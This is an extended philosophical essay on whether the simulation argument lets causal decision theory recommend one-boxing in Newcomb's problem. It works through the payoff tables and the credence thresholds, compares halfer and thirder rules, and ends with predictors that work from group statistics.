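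Neal objects that people can reconsider an opinion and reach a very different conclusion. This seems right for his version of the problem, where the agent has plenty of time to think after the Predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn counts someone as decided only if she also intends not to reconsider. An agent who reconsiders in front of the boxes had not decided in Spohn's sense, so her decision comes too late to influence the prediction. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

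In Spohn's graph, one decision influences both the act and the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that in the simulation argument, by contrast, the agent can influence either her physical choice or the prediction, but not both.

### How the simulation argument developed

The idea that a Predictor might work by simulation predates the argument. Neal quotes Lewis, who wrote in 1979 that one could predict his choice by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament and seeing what it did. Neal finds it strange that writers kept describing such simulations without noticing that the agent might not know whether she was the simulation.

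The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed this in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and thought he might be the first. He had previously believed that Newcomb's problem was contradictory, because a Predictor would leave no room for free will. His new solution began by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, a perfect simulation of a person is that person, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

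Aaronson imagined an agent who stands in front of the boxes and remembers Camp Kirkville, a counsellor called Andrew and a hidden candy bar. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. To predict this choice, the Predictor must also predict the memories. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", meaning that it is as hard as predicting anything else about you. When a reader doubted that people can base their choices on anything they like, he narrowed the requirement so that the Predictor must be able to predict only those aspects of the agent and her surroundings that might affect her choice.

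He concluded that she should take one box, because her choice also takes place inside the Predictor. This, he wrote, explains how she can affect the million without "backwards-in-time causation". Aaronson used the argument again in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*. One reader of the lecture asked what the simulated agent would find when it opened the box. Another suggested that the Predictor could end the simulation at that point, since it would already know what it needed. Neal also cites a 2013 book by Aaronson that includes the argument.

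Neal had published his own version in 2006, under the heading "Dangers of fantastic assumptions" in a paper on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence and position in the world. *Outside the Box*, an article from FQxI, a foundation that supports physics research, credits Neal and Aaronson among the researchers who reached the solution independently. A mathematics student later came up with it again in the post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* and learned of the earlier versions from Neal's comment there.

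In August 2026, Neal treated the argument much more fully, with explicit probabilities for both EDT and CDT. He thinks an accuracy as high as 0.9999 would require the Predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. Otherwise it could miss a memory that surfaced while she was deliberating, or her pencil breaking in the middle of a calculation.

### The order of events

In a simulated version of Newcomb's problem, there are two choices:

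1. The Predictor scans the agent's brain and body in the examination room.
2. It simulates her deliberation. The simulated agent believes she is standing in front of two boxes that the Predictor has already filled, and she chooses.
3. The Predictor puts the million in the real opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and leaves it empty if she took both.
4. The real agent enters the second room, deliberates, chooses and keeps the money.

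The simulation must finish before the real agent starts deliberating, so it has to run faster than real life. Neal mentions that the Predictor could instead slow down time for the real agent, for instance by placing her in a strong gravitational field. The simulation must also include the rooms, since what she sees there will affect her thoughts.

Quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing it. Neal thinks a close simulation may still be possible in principle but could sometimes choose differently from the real agent. He therefore treats the simulation and the agent as two people who make two choices.

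Only the simulated choice comes before the prediction, so the agent now deliberating can influence the prediction if she is the simulated agent but not if she is the real one.

She can be in doubt about this only if the simulation is conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a person has experiences. If functionalism is false and the simulation has no experiences, an agent who knows she is conscious can conclude that she is real. According to CDT, she should then take both boxes.

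The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that she is a simulation. If she saw a flicker on the wall that was missing from the real room, the real agent would know from its absence that she was real. The simulation must therefore reproduce every clue, and the simulated agent must believe, as the real agent does, that the Predictor has already made its prediction, although in her case this is false. Aaronson considers an agent who pinches herself to prove that she is real, and replies that her simulated double would do the same.

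If both assumptions hold, the agent can know the whole sequence of events and still not know where she is in it. Her degree of belief that she is the simulated agent is a self-locating credence, a degree of belief about which person one is or what moment it is. In a comment on the student's post, a defender of the argument compares her to a person who knows that she descends from someone famous but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. This kind of uncertainty poses no special problem for CDT.

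### The payoffs to the real agent

The simulated agent will never spend any money, and the Predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. If she cares only about what happens to her, her choice makes no difference to anything she values. An agent who would care only about herself if she were the simulation should therefore decide as if she were real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, because her choice can't change what is already in them.

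The argument therefore also assumes that the simulated agent wants the real agent to have the money. Aaronson treats this as part of the problem, while the student admits that it may be where the argument fails. Neal defends it by arguing that the two agents think almost exactly alike and that the simulated one is never sure she isn't real. He adds that a person also changes from minute to minute. Someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future, yet every decision is about the future.

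With this assumption, one can value every outcome by what the real agent receives:

| | Agent is real, simulation took one box | Agent is real, simulation took both | Agent is simulated, real one takes one box | Agent is simulated, real one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

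The usual dominance argument no longer works, because taking both boxes is better in the first two columns and worse in the last two. If the agent is real, taking one box costs her $1,000, whatever the simulation did. If the agent is simulated, taking one box puts the million in the real agent's opaque box. The real agent's choice determines whether she also gets the visible $1,000.

### The causal margin and the evidential margin

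The remaining assumption in Neal's calculation is that the agent has a credence of one half in being real. He assumes that nothing she knows tells her which agent she is, and that her choice doesn't tell her either. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is then

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing has this advantage whatever she thinks the other agent will do, because the difference between the rows is constant within each half of the table. The value of each option, however, depends on what she expects the other agent to do. If she thinks the other agent is equally likely to take one box or both, as the student assumes, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing is worth $250,750.

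Neal also averages the payoffs for the real and the simulated agent:

| | Other agent takes one box | Other agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| Takes both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

In this table, taking one box is better by $499,500 whatever the other agent does. A dominance argument therefore now supports one-boxing.

The evidential theorist also considers what her choice suggests about the other agent's. If R is the probability that the two choices match, the values are:

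- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500
- Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

One-boxing is worth $999,000 × R more than two-boxing, where R is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth $950,050 and two-boxing $50,950, a difference of $899,100. At 0.99, the difference is $989,010.

So for a good Predictor, EDT's margin is nearly twice CDT's. Neal explains that one agent's choice brings a benefit of $499,500, and there are two agents. If both take one box, the real agent gets $1,000,000, and if both take two, she gets $1,000. The difference is $999,000, or twice $499,500. CDT counts only what the deliberating agent's own choice would cause. EDT also counts the expected benefit from the other agent choosing the same way, which is smaller when R is lower.

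One can separate the two parts of the evidential margin. Taking one box instead of two raises the probability that the other agent takes one box from 1 − R to R, an increase of 2R − 1. The other agent's one-boxing is also worth $499,500 on average. Therefore

$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R

At an R of one half, the agent's choice tells her nothing about the other agent, and both theories give a margin of $499,500.

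CDT's margin is the same for any R only if all the Predictor's errors come from differences between the simulated and the real choice. Neal mentions that a careless assistant could also fill the boxes incorrectly. Suppose the simulation always matches the real agent, but the assistant gets the opaque box wrong a quarter of the time. If the agent is simulated, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75, which is worth only $500,000. CDT's margin falls to $249,500.

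### How small the credence can be

The agent can take one box even if her credence in being simulated is far below one half. Call that credence s. The following derivation extends Neal's sum and is not his. The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

This is positive when s × 1,001,000 is greater than 1,000, so one-boxing is better when

s > 1/1001

| Credence s in being simulated | Advantage of one-boxing |
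|---|---|
| 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 1/4 | $249,250 |
| 0.01 | $9,010 |
| 1/1001 | $0 |
| 0.0001 | −$900 |

A credence of about one in a thousand that she is the simulation is enough for the agent, although FQxI's article advises her always to assume that she is.

This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.001 for backward causation because a simulated agent gives up nothing by taking one box, while an agent whose choice causes the earlier prediction gives up the visible $1,000. If the transparent box held $100,000, s would have to be above 1/11.

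The simulated agent doesn't have to care about the real agent as much as about herself, either. Suppose she values each of the real agent's dollars at a fraction c of what a dollar would be worth to her if she were real. With s at one half, the advantage of one-boxing is

½ × c × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000

and one-boxing is better when c is above 0.001. Even slight concern for the real agent is enough, but complete indifference makes c zero, and then no value of s below 1 favours one-boxing.

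Lewis's formula can handle this uncertainty. His dependency hypotheses are about the agent's own present choice, and the simulated agent and the real agent each make a separate choice, so different hypotheses can be true of them in the same world. The agent's credence in each hypothesis therefore depends partly on how likely she thinks it is that she is the simulated one.

### Rules for self-locating credence

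Philosophers disagree about how to assign credences of this kind. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers answer one half, because she knew that she would wake at least once whatever happened, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

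If the agent is certain that the Predictor runs exactly one conscious simulation, both rules give her a credence of one half in being simulated, because both divide credence evenly between the copies in a given world and here there is only one world to consider. A rule would have to give her a credence below 1/1001 in being the simulation to reverse the advice. Dividing credence evenly also assumes that there are two agents. Neal notes that this is unclear for a computer program that runs twice in identical surroundings, which might amount to two conscious beings or one.

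The rules give different results when the agent doesn't know whether there is a simulation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the Predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the Predictor simulates the agent and fills the box according to her choice. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the box at random. The Predictor is therefore always right after tails and right half the time after heads, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

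A halfer gives each result of the coin a credence of one half. She then splits the half for tails equally between being simulated and being real, so her credence in being simulated is one quarter. A thirder counts three possible agents, one after heads and two after tails, and gives each a credence of one third.

With these credences, the simulation threshold formula gives CDT's margin:

- Halfing: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250
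- Thirding: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Both rules recommend one-boxing by a wide margin. CDT's margin depends on the source of the Predictor's errors as well as its accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the margin is $499,500 if all the errors come from an imperfect simulation and $249,500 if they all come from the careless assistant.

To see when the choice of rule affects the advice, let h be the agent's initial credence that the Predictor runs a conscious simulation. Her credence in being simulated is then:

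- Halfing: h / 2
- Thirding: h / (1 + h)

Thirding gives the higher figure unless h is 0 or 1, because it gives extra weight to worlds with more copies of the agent. With a threshold of 1/1001, a halfer should take one box when h is above 2/1001, or about 0.002, and a thirder should do so when h is above 0.001. Their advice differs only when the agent's initial credence, h, lies between those two values.

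An agent can therefore have serious doubts about the argument and still follow it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the Predictor uses simulation, and a 10% chance that such a simulation would be conscious. Then h is 0.01, and one-boxing is better by $4,005 under halfing and by about $8,911 under thirding.

Cooper and colleagues have another reason for using a generalised form of thirding. They want CDT to recommend the policy that an agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began, judged by its average result. In their coin example, the one-boxing policy is worth $750,000 and the two-boxing policy $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The agent faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails, or 1.5 times on average. Multiplying the thirder's margin by 1.5 gives exactly $499,000, while multiplying the halfer's gives only about $373,900.

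This relationship also explains the thirder's threshold. A Predictor that simulates the agent with probability h, and otherwise fills the box at random, has an accuracy of ½ + h/2. When h is 0.001, the accuracy is 0.5005, which is also where EDT begins to recommend one-boxing in the original problem. A halfer who follows CDT would one-box only once the accuracy reached about 0.501.

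## Testing whether the simulation argument avoids backward causation

In the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the commenter who had called independence an axiom of CDT objected that simulating a decision is "just one way of having backward-causality", because the Predictor acts on the decision before the agent makes it. Neal replied that the agent may be the simulation the Predictor is running to find out what to put in the box. If so, she acts before the Predictor does.

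The student then named the real agent A and the simulated agent B. B's choice influences the prediction, A's choice doesn't, and neither choice influences the other. An outside observer would see no effect that came before its cause. The student thought the case looks like backward causation only to the agents, because neither knows whether she is A or B.

The commenter still felt the real decision was "entangled" with something earlier. Neal answered that one can treat A and B as two people making two decisions. He added that people often have to act without knowing whether it is too late to influence someone else's decision. An applicant who sends a late reference to a committee that may already have met is in this position, and CDT applies to her choice without difficulty.

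### The case for calling it a relabelling

The commenter could have made a stronger case from the arithmetic. Suppose one agent has a credence of one half that her choice causes the earlier prediction, and another has a credence of one half that she is the simulation. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

- Backward causation: ½ × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000
- Simulation: ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

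The thresholds are also almost the same, at 1/1000 and 1/1001. Both agents leave behind a visible $1,000 and take only a box that, as far as they have been told, the Predictor has already filled or left empty.

The real agent's position also looks suspicious. She is the only one who receives any money, and by the time she leaves the $1,000 behind, the simulated choice is over, so leaving it gains her nothing. Agents like her do well only because their simulations reasoned the same way earlier. A critic could say that she is acting as if her choice could affect the earlier prediction, and that "I may be the simulation" only makes this sound respectable.

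However, similar sums are weak evidence that the simulation argument involves backward causation. The formula for backward causation also fits the case where the assistant secretly changes the box after the agent chooses, which involves only ordinary forward causation. CDT multiplies a possible gain by the agent's credence that the choice would produce it, so any two ways of producing the million will lead to similar figures.

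The $500 difference comes from the number of choices. With backward causation, a single choice both fills the box and gives up the $1,000, whereas with a simulation, B fills the box and A gives up the $1,000.

The two credences are also about different things. An agent could learn from a complete description of events and their causes whether her choice causes the earlier prediction, but not whether she is A or B.

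The simulation argument and backward causation imply different payoffs when the real agent accidentally departs from the simulated choice. Suppose that the simulated agent took one box, and that the real agent is about to do the same when a noise distracts her and she takes both. If the Predictor used the simulation, she gets $1,001,000. If her choice unfailingly causes the prediction, the opaque box was empty and she gets $1,000. The real agent's choice doesn't affect a prediction based on the simulation, so the bilking argument does not undermine the simulation argument. A real agent who peeked into the box and did the opposite of what the Predictor expected would only show that the Predictor had made a mistake.

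### Four changes to the case

Another test is to change the facts of the case and see which agents then get different advice. The table compares four. The first follows ordinary CDT and is certain that she is real and can't influence the prediction. The second also thinks she is real but has a credence of one half in backward causation. The third follows FDT, so she considers what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output wherever it is run. The fourth accepts the simulation argument and, before the change, has a credence of one half that she is the simulation.

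| Change | Ordinary CDT | CDT with backward causation | FDT | Simulation argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The prediction rests on group statistics | Both boxes | One box, if she keeps her credence | Probably both boxes | Both boxes |
| (b) The agent is truthfully told she is real | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes, if the simulation wasn't told the same | Both boxes, if the simulation wasn't told the same |
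| (c) The simulation cares only for itself | Both boxes | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| (d) The simulation is not conscious | Both boxes | One box | One box | Both boxes |

The ordinary causal theorist loses $1,000 by one-boxing in every row. The other entries need more explanation.

If the Predictor uses only group statistics, it runs no simulation that the agent could be, so the simulation argument gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. She can still take one box if she believes in backward causation. With a credence of ½ in it and a Predictor accuracy of 0.77, one-boxing is better on average by ½ × 0.54 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $269,000. But the statistics give her an ordinary explanation of the Predictor's success, which is a good reason to lower that credence. She should take both boxes once her credence falls below about 0.0019.

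The entry for FDT is less certain. Neal points out that a Predictor of this kind has no model of the agent's decision procedure, which suggests that FDT recommends two-boxing. The agent's procedure might still be linked to the earlier participants' choices, which gave the Predictor its statistics, but he finds this "rather extravagant". If FDT recommends taking both boxes here, its followers, like causal theorists, will usually leave with $1,000. They could no longer claim that they do better than causal theorists whenever the Predictor is good.

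If the agent is told she is real and can rely on the message, her credence in being simulated falls to zero and she takes both boxes. But to predict her reaction to the message, the Predictor has to include it in the simulation, where it is false. Since both the real and the simulated agent were certain to hear the message, neither can use it to work out which she is.

In general, suppose that the real agent is certain to hear the message and that the simulated agent would hear it with probability m. An agent who began with a credence of one half in being simulated should then have a credence of

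m / (1 + m)

One-boxing is better whenever m is above 0.001. So even if the message is true when the real agent hears it, two-boxing is justified only if she is at least 99.9% sure that her simulation wouldn't have heard it.

If the speaker never lies, even to simulations, the Predictor has simulated an agent in a different situation. If the simulated agent hears nothing and takes one box, while the real agent hears the message and takes both, the real agent gets $1,001,000 and the Predictor is wrong. The same thing happens in a case Neal mentions, where the simulation is conscious but so crude that it notices it is a simulation. In both cases the agents can tell whether they are simulated, and the Predictor can't be accurate about people who use this knowledge.

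An agent who follows FDT can also collect the $1,001,000 if her procedure can output "one box" without the message and "both boxes" with it. This assumes that she may hold one output fixed while supposing that the other changes, and whether FDT allows this is unsettled. An agent who believes in backward causation already thought she was real, so the message doesn't affect her choice.

If a simulated agent would care only about herself, the real agent's possible gain of $1,000,000 counts for nothing, and the advantage of one-boxing becomes ½ × $0 − ½ × $1,000 = −$500. This calculation assumes that the simulation ends once she has chosen. If it continued and she could spend simulated money, she would have her own reason to take both simulated boxes. An agent who follows FDT takes one box even if she is selfish. If she is real, the same output of her decision procedure that leaves the $1,000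 behind has also filled her box, and if she is simulated, her choice affects nothing she cares about.

An agent who knows that she is conscious can rule out being a simulation without consciousness. Neal would treat this case like prediction from group statistics, though he doesn't argue for that. A doubt of about 0.2% about whether the simulation lacks experiences is enough for CDT to recommend one box again. FDT recommends one box whether or not the simulation is conscious, since a program can run her decision procedure without feeling anything. When the simulation is conscious, CDT already gives the same advice, and Neal considers FDT superfluous in that case. He isn't sure that a simulation can be too accurate to treat like group statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious.

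When the agent can trust the message, the simulation argument gives the same advice as ordinary CDT in all four rows. Someone who believes in backward causation takes one box in every row unless she has changed her mind about the causes, and her choice doesn't depend on whether a simulation has feelings or wants to help anyone. These differences are good evidence that the simulation argument is not backward causation under another name.

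Someone could still insist that the real choice causes the prediction because it is correlated with the simulated choice, and Price and Liu's dilemma shows how hard it is to refute this use of "cause" without begging the question. But this use would give the chooser a reason to take one box even when she knew she was real, and the simulation argument gives her no reason to do so in that case.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

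Neal has another case, which bears on whether the real and simulated agents are really making separate decisions. The Predictor can't copy anyone perfectly, so it runs three simulations with slight random differences and follows the majority. The agents can also choose at random, in a way that the Predictor cannot foresee. Suppose that the real agent and all three simulated agents take one box with the same probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulated agents take one box is

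q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real agent then expects

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

If p is 1, she gets exactly $1,000,000. The average is highest when

p(1 − p) = 1/6000

which gives a p of about 0.99983. Each agent then takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real agent sometimes collects the extra $1,000, which is worth about 17 cents on average. Occasionally two simulated agents take both boxes and she loses the million, which costs about 8 cents. The net gain is about eight cents.

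The agents reach the same figure when they reason from the inside. Each has a one-in-four chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. She has a three-in-four chance of being simulated, but then her choice matters only if the other two simulated agents disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

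This is zero at the same value of p. If the agents take one box slightly more often than that, taking both becomes the better choice, and if they take one box slightly less often, taking one becomes better. This is why Neal calls the probability stable.

He concludes that we should not treat the real and simulated agents as one person who necessarily makes one choice. If they always chose alike, the real agent could get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, so randomising could never get her more than $1,000,000. The eight cents come from cases where the real agent takes both boxes and most of her simulations take one.

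This shows that there are several choices, but perhaps not several deciders in any deeper sense. A functional theorist could say that a single procedure chose the probability p. She would choose the same p and gain the same eight cents.

Neal does not discuss the formula's other solution. The advantage of one-boxing is also zero when p is about 0.00017, and below that it is negative. An agent who is almost certain that the others will take both boxes should therefore take both herself, because her vote would change nothing. If all four think this way, the real agent leaves with $1,000. With three simulations, CDT recommends one box only if the agent thinks the others are at least slightly likely to take one, whereas with a single simulation it recommended one box whatever she expected the other to do. The new condition is very weak, but a causal theorist who thinks of the agents as separate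 people has to accept it. An agent who was certain that her own choice caused the prediction would not have to think about the others.

### Whether the agent still faces Newcomb's problem

Even if all the causes run forwards, the simulation argument may address a different problem from Newcomb's. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the Predictor has already filled the boxes, and Neal's own conditions leave participants no doubts about the set-up. An agent who may be a simulation doesn't know that anybody has filled the boxes, since her choice may come first.

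Neal accepts that one can read the conditions this way. On that reading, he says, no Newcomb problem can have a nearly perfect Predictor, because only a simulation could predict people that well. If one allows the simulated version, CDT recommends taking one box. He thinks the case loses its force as an objection to CDT on either reading.

If the reply is right, the simulation argument cannot show that CDT recommends one-boxing in the problem as Nozick told it. In that story the agent is certain that her choice comes after the prediction, so she must give no credence to being simulated. A case for backward causation likewise fails if the story excludes backward causation. The simulation argument does show what a causal theorist should do if the most plausible way of building a very good Predictor leaves her unsure whether she is being simulated.

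Neal also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that a Predictor able to simulate people might have simulated the whole scenario, with no real agent and no money. This possibility makes the agent's choice less important on average, but it shouldn't reverse the advice, because it makes no difference which boxes she takes if nobody gets paid.

### Whether good prediction requires simulation

The other objection is that the simulation argument does not cover a Predictor that works without simulation. Neal replies that a Predictor could not reach an accuracy such as 0.9999 with people in any other way. Statistical prediction compares a person with similar people in the past, and the more the Predictor measures about her brain, the fewer similar people there are. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations. Using finer details would require knowing how the brain works, and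 applying that knowledge in enough detail would amount to simulating her thoughts.

The student gives a different reason in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. If the Predictor could not follow some process in the agent's mind, the agent could base her choice on that process and defeat the prediction. People are poor at choosing at random, but their attempts to do so depend on so much of what is happening in the brain that a Predictor would have to simulate most of it.

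These arguments make it plausible that simulation is necessary, but they don't prove it. People with settled opinions about Newcomb's problem might be easy to predict from a short conversation. Neal can answer that the Predictor must also be right about people who think hard and change their minds. It is harder to exclude the possibility that a Predictor could infer someone's choice from the state of her brain without going through her thoughts one by one. If it could, she would have no reason to think that she was inside the calculation, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes even at an accuracy of 0.9999.

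### Predicting from groups

Neal doesn't regard it as a weakness that the argument covers only Predictors that use simulation, because he thinks taking both boxes is correct when there is no simulation. To support this, he describes a Predictor that somebody could build today. It sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as their birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy. It then needs the number of people in each group who would take one box.

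Asking people what they would take wouldn't be reliable, so the Predictor recruits some from each group, falsely tells them that it has a certain accuracy, and watches what they take. It might also bribe others to pose as earlier participants and vouch for its record. If the results would support only a lower accuracy, it starts again with new recruits and a lower figure. Once it can achieve the accuracy it announces, it can run the real game without lying.

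In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the Predictor expects each person to do what most of her group does, it is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it predicts one-boxing for everybody in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then correct for 77% of both. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing $231,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing while causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, even though the Predictor uses only group statistics.

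The agent must not know both her group and what the Predictor does with it, or she would be in the position of the philosophy student in the game-show story. The Predictor can avoid this by keeping its groups secret or by using facts that people rarely know about themselves. The agent may still think she is unusual in some way the Predictor has missed. Neal admits that this makes a genuine case hard to guarantee, but he needs only one that readers can easily imagine.

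A 1992 experiment suggests that the idea is realistic. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers and had a good record. No such program existed, and only about a dollar was at stake, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from those answers. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people's answers and choices.

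### The impersonal version and the reasons for two-boxing

Neal uses the smoking lesion to explain why the agent should take both boxes from such a Predictor. Nearly everybody agrees that a person who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop in the original case. In Neal's version, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. People with the lesion tend to adopt a rule like CDT, under which they should smoke, and they also tend to get cancer. He thinks they should still smoke, since following another rule wouldn't remove the lesion.

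His next step is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor treats everyone alike. If most people in the population would take one box, it puts the million in everybody's opaque box, and otherwise it puts the million in nobody's. The participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. An agent who thinks that the two are equally likely, and that she is typical, will take her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, her credence that the share is 80% becomes

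(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet within any one population, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. If the boxes contain the million, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. If they don't, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. Neal concludes that one-boxers can't ask two-boxers why they aren't rich.

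An evidential theorist can raise the question again by comparing populations. If half of all towns have 80% one-boxers and half have 20%, the average one-boxer gets $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000, because most one-boxers live in towns with full boxes. Neal considers a similar comparison for groups of people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers that a person's choice doesn't determine which group she belongs to. A committed one-boxer will ask why that matters, but the causal theorist's answer is easier to accept when the comparison is between towns, because taking one box doesn't move anybody to a richer town.

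Neal also uses an election to illustrate evidential reasoning. A woman who supports the liberal candidate is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Her decision to vote would be evidence that other conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the other side. EDT therefore advises her to stay at home, because voting would be bad news about the result. CDT may also advise her to stay at home, but because one vote is so unlikely to matter.

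Neal then returns to individual predictions, imagining a town of Norwegian and Italian families who differ in religion, diet and reading. The Predictor is right 80% of the time, and nobody knows whether it uses church lists, library records, restaurant bills or bowling scores. If the agent knew exactly how her background had shaped both her choice and the prediction, he thinks it would be obvious that she should take both boxes. Since that is true of every possible explanation, she should take both without knowing which is correct. He suspects that people find this hard to see because there are so many possible explanations, whereas the smoking case has only one, the lesion.

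Arif Ahmed rejects this step. He thinks the agent faces two different problems, because her choice is evidence about the box before she learns the explanation but not afterwards. Neal tests this with a story from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene is the common cause and a test for it costs $500. Neal argues that if the agent would take both boxes whatever the result, she might as well take both now and save the money.

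An evidential theorist could agree that the test is a waste of money, but she would probably refuse it even if it were free. Suppose that the two variants of the gene are equally common, that the gene determines what the Predictor does, and that wanting the test is no evidence of having either variant. Taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000, while one-boxing without the test is worth $800,000 at an accuracy of 0.8. She would turn down free information because she knows that either result would lead her to take both boxes. Ahmed's distinction makes her refusal consistent, though many people will find her reason strange.

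Neal's advice to take both boxes also depends on the agent's confidence that the Predictor uses groups. He doesn't consider an agent who merely suspects a simulation. Under the halfer's rule, a causal theorist should take one box if her credence in a conscious simulation exceeds about 0.2%. Such a suspicion would be hard to justify with present technology and an accuracy of 0.77. It would be much easier to justify if the Predictor were right 9,999 times in 10,000, because by Neal's own argument a simulation would then be the most likely explanation. The ordinary causal calculation does not depend on the accuracy R, but R can still change what a causal theorist should do because it is evidence about how the Predictor works.
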